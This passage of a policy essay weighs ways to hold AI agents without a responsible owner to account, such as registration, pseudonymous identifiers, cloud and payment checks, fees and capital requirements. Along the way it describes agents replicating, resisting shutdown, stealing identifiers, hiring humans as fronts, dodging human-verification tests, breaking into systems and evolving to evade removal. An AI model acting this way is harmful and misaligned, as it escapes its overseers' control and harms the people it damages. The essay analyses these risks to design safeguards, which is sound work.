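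Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication less weight as they revised these rules. Anthropic's intermediate step, the 2024 checkpoint, called for further testing but did not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. In its April 2025 rules, OpenAI reserved its binding categories for risks that met several criteria, including being plausible, measurable and severe. It judged that replication did not yet meet them all.

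Measurement is a weaker reason now that Air and colleagues have tested the whole sequence, from breaking in to producing a working copy. Unlike the companies, *The Singapore Consensus* suggests that researchers track replication, resistance to shutdown and agents' ability to improve the software around them as early signs of loss of control.

A company might reply that replication is dangerous mainly in combination with other abilities, such as hacking, which OpenAI does track. That argument is fair when the model is closed and its developer guards the weights. It is less persuasive when the model is open-weight, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

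### Rajagopalan's six layers

Rajagopalan's proposal is the most complete of those for keeping a responsible person within a court's reach. According to Marginal Revolution, she combines six layers of rules taken from those that already govern aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and commercial road vehicles.

| Layer | What it involves | Effect on an agent with no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A register shows who stands behind the agent | It can't register honestly, so companies have a reason to refuse it |
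| Identification | The agent presents its identifier when it acts | It has no identifier of its own, but might steal one |
| Verification | Others check that the identifier is genuine | An invented identifier fails, but a stolen one may pass |
| Financial responsibility | The responsible party shows that money is available for damage | Nobody provides the money, unless an earlier owner left a bond or insurance |
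| Lifecycle traceability | Records follow the agent from its creation to its retirement | They may lead to a past owner if the agent was once registered |
| Suspension | Somebody can halt the agent's activity | It works only where a company that obeys the order runs the machine |

The layers would have helped most in the two cases above. Registration would have given Shambaugh the name of the agent's owner, and a bond posted before the translator died could have paid the burned customer. If an agent never had an honest owner, the scheme depends on other people refusing to deal with that agent.

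Rajagopalan takes this idea from maritime law. Cowen and Pearson quote her proposal to treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a nationality, which is "presumptively unlawful", so that any company obeying the rules may refuse to serve it. Maritime law also lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner is bankrupt or unknown. This part of the comparison is weaker, because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while a copy of an open-weight model is worth almost nothing to a buyer and the agent may have other copies. A court would have to find the agent's money instead.

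In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes registering AI agents, drawing on systems such as company registers and securities identifiers. As with many company registers, a fraudster could register an agent under someone else's name if no official checks who is behind it.

Registration would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A student who runs an agent at home to sort her photographs would have to fill in forms, while someone planning a fraud would probably ignore the requirement. A government could limit this burden by requiring registration only for agents that handle money, rent large amounts of computing power or do other risky work.

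### Identifiers that protect the owner's name

An agent could prove that someone is responsible for it without revealing who. The workshop behind the AI Frontiers article designed a system for this. An owner registers her agent with a third-party registry, which gives the agent a pseudonymous identifier. As with a number plate, a stranger can learn very little from the identifier, but the registry can link it to a person.

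Suppose the freight company's agent orders spare parts from a supplier. The supplier might check only that the agent's identifier exists. For a large order, it could also ask the registry whether the agent may spend that much. If the agent damaged the supplier's systems, the supplier could use a legal process to learn the freight company's name. Until then, the registry or a neutral third party would keep the name private.

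Companies could begin with existing technical standards, and the system would not require a new law or government body. Srinivasan reports that NIST, the American standards agency, made agent identity a core research priority in February 2026. The system would also have to record when an agent splits into copies or merges with another, and work for agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

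An ownerless agent couldn't honestly get an identifier, because it has no owner to name. But checking is optional in the workshop's design, so the agent could still trade with anyone who didn't ask for one. Compulsory checks would prevent more of these trades but reduce privacy further. A registry that handled every request could compile a detailed record of what people's agents buy and whom they contact, which an employee or a hacker could misuse. People might also have to prove more often that they weren't agents.

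### Checks by cloud and payment companies

Even an agent that ignores the register needs a computer to run on. Cowen and Pearson suggest that cloud companies should ask for credentials before renting out computers, and that anyone who deals with an unregistered agent might become liable for what it does. These measures could affect an ownerless agent even if nobody had identified or caught it. They would work best if a few large companies continued to own most of the computing power for rent. They wouldn't affect an agent running an open-weight model on private hardware, or one that had stolen somebody's password.

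An agent could also pay a person to open an account for it. Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire people for physical work through a platform called RentAHuman. The police could at least question the person who opened the account, but Cowen and Pearson expect that such people would often have too little money to compensate a victim.

Making companies liable for strangers' agents would encourage them to refuse doubtful customers, including lawful ones. Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to ownerless agents, and its check correctly identifies 99% of the agents and 99% of the lawful customers. It would catch 99 agents but also flag 9,999 lawful customers, or 101 for every agent caught. The company could investigate each case before closing an account, but if it were liable in the meantime, it might close every flagged account.

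Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* gives an example of how this kind of pressure can go wrong. From 2013 the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop lawful but unpopular businesses, such as payday lenders and gun dealers. The department ended the programme in 2017 after acknowledging the damage to legitimate businesses. Broughel blames the choice of targets and thinks governments can act fairly through intermediaries if a public law directs the pressure at conduct nobody defends. Such a law would prevent officials from pursuing businesses they merely dislike, though it wouldn't prevent false alarms.

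Payment companies face a similar trade-off. Workshop participants considered limits on the transactions agents can make and procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts. But if the limits are too strict, agents may move to cryptocurrency. Extending identity checks to the whole economy would be burdensome and hard to enforce evenly, so Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person approves it.

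That restraint would stay in the model after the translation agent's owner died, so the agent might have stopped when it could no longer ask him. But someone who wanted a self-funding agent could train the restraint out of an open-weight model.

Shutting down only some agents may also make the remaining ones harder to catch. Cowen and Pearson compare shutting down agents to using antibiotics. If a few survive because they are better at hiding and then copy themselves, later agents will tend to share that ability. This is a reason to remove many copies together, though doing so requires companies to share information about their customers.

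### Making automated activity cost more

Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how automated customers rent computers, and adding friction for fully automated accounts. Friction here means anything that makes an action slower or more expensive, such as a fee, a delay or a test meant to be easy for people but hard for programs.

Broughel uses email spam to explain why even a tiny fee could help. Someone who sends ten million messages now pays almost nothing. At a penny per message, she would pay $100,000, while an ordinary person who sent ten a day would pay about $36 a year. Such a fee is hard to collect on email because email has no central payment point, but he thinks cloud and payment companies could collect one on agents' transactions.

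A fee doesn't require anyone to know who owns the agent, so it would apply to an ownerless agent as readily as to any other customer of those companies. It would reduce abuse that depends on huge numbers of cheap actions, but would do little against an agent that needed only one successful break-in. Lawful businesses would pay too. At a penny per transaction, a firm whose agents made a million small purchases a month would owe $10,000.

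Tests meant to keep programs out are less promising, because agents may learn to pass them. Cowen and Pearson report that agents in an experiment called AI Village tried to complete such a test to confirm they were human. Harder tests might stop more agents, but they would also exclude some people, especially those with poor eyesight.

### Capital requirements

Cowen and Pearson consider, as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation, whether ownerless agents should have to hold money that a court could take. Banks have to hold capital partly so that they lose their own money when a risk goes wrong, and an agent with money to lose might likewise be more careful.

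Making an AI agent pay for harm it causes would work only under demanding conditions. The agent must keep the same identity between causing the harm and paying for it, and it must care enough about money to avoid losing it. A court must also be able to trace the harm to the agent and seize its money. Cowen and Pearson think many agents would value money because they need it to buy computing power, but they admit they don't know what future agents will want.

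The amount required depends heavily on how often courts trace the harm. Take the agent from the earlier legal example, which can earn $5,000 from a shortcut that has a one in ten chance of doing $1 million of damage. If courts trace every case, the company loses its capital, K, and the $5,000 it earned one time in ten. The shortcut stops being profitable when:

0.1 × (K + 5,000) > 5,000

K therefore has to exceed $45,000 to deter the agent, though guaranteeing the victim full compensation would take $995,000. If courts trace only one case in ten, K has to exceed $495,000. If they trace one in a hundred, no capital requirement is enough by itself, because even paying full damages would cost the agent an average of only $1,000 for each shortcut worth $5,000.

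Each increase in K would also make it harder for small, careful operators to enter the market. Insurance could reduce this burden. Cowen and Pearson suggest requiring an agent to be insured before it buys computing power, much as drivers must be insured before using the road. But insurers base their prices partly on past accidents, and an agent that could abandon its identity would also leave its record behind.

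A capital requirement would also create a problem for an ownerless agent, which would have to earn or borrow the money before it could register. By then, it may have shown that it can survive without registering. Cowen and Pearson answer that registration would still be attractive, because money held outside the legal system is harder to use for buying property or enforcing contracts. That seems plausible for an agent with a lawful business, but less so for one that lives on fraud, because it has little need for courts.

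An AI agent could also act outside its registered company. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. An AI system would run the company and identify itself through it with a secret digital key, which would give a court a stable defendant with assets. However, Arbel and colleagues assume that the A-corp has a human owner, and an agent could still do its most dangerous work outside the company without signing anything with the key.

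Cowen and Pearson also worry that the scheme might reward the wrong agents, because those that cared most about money would accumulate the most. An agent that could afford a fine might also treat it as the price of breaking the rules. The scheme's most dependable benefit is therefore compensation. A victim could recover some money even if the agent had not feared losing it.

### Whether to act before such agents exist

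Qu and colleagues argue for preparing early. They accept that self-sovereign agents may be rare, but point out that early malware and networks of hijacked computers also seemed marginal and still had lasting effects. Nobody could simply recall such an agent after its release.

Delay could be harmful if an agent spread quickly. Australia didn't hear about the Medicare breach for twelve weeks. In the earlier model of replication, 100 copies of an agent would be expected to grow to about 6,700 in that time, given a daily birth rate of 0.15 and a daily removal rate of 0.10. This figure only illustrates the effect of waiting, because no one has seen an agent grow like this in the real world.

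Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, think governments should focus on the people and companies behind agents. They think the main risk comes from the powers people give to capable systems, rather than from machines developing their own intentions. They also warn that an action may pass through so many agents and companies that nobody answers for it in practice, even when technical records show where it began. Schiavi similarly warns in Undark that debating whether agents deserve rights would distract from the urgent task of keeping people responsible for them.

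The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this second view. OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and Anthropic ran the models in its four incidents. Even the agent that attacked Shambaugh had a human owner. Legislation on bank accounts for ownerless agents would not have addressed any of these cases, but requiring companies to report breaches promptly could have helped Australia find out sooner.

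But the choice is less stark for measures that work on agents both with and without an owner. Reporting duties, registration for risky uses and plans for closing many accounts at once would help governments deal with known companies now, and would give them some of the tools they need against ownerless agents. Governments have good reason to start with these measures and test how many lawful users they inconvenience.

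Governments can wait to introduce capital requirements for ownerless agents, because the law would first have to let such agents hold assets, which might encourage people to release more of them. Governments could decide in advance what evidence would justify introducing the requirements, as companies do with their if-then commitments. One trigger would be a confirmed case in which an agent kept running for a month after its last known host had closed its account, and investigators could find nobody able to stop it or pay for the harm it had caused.
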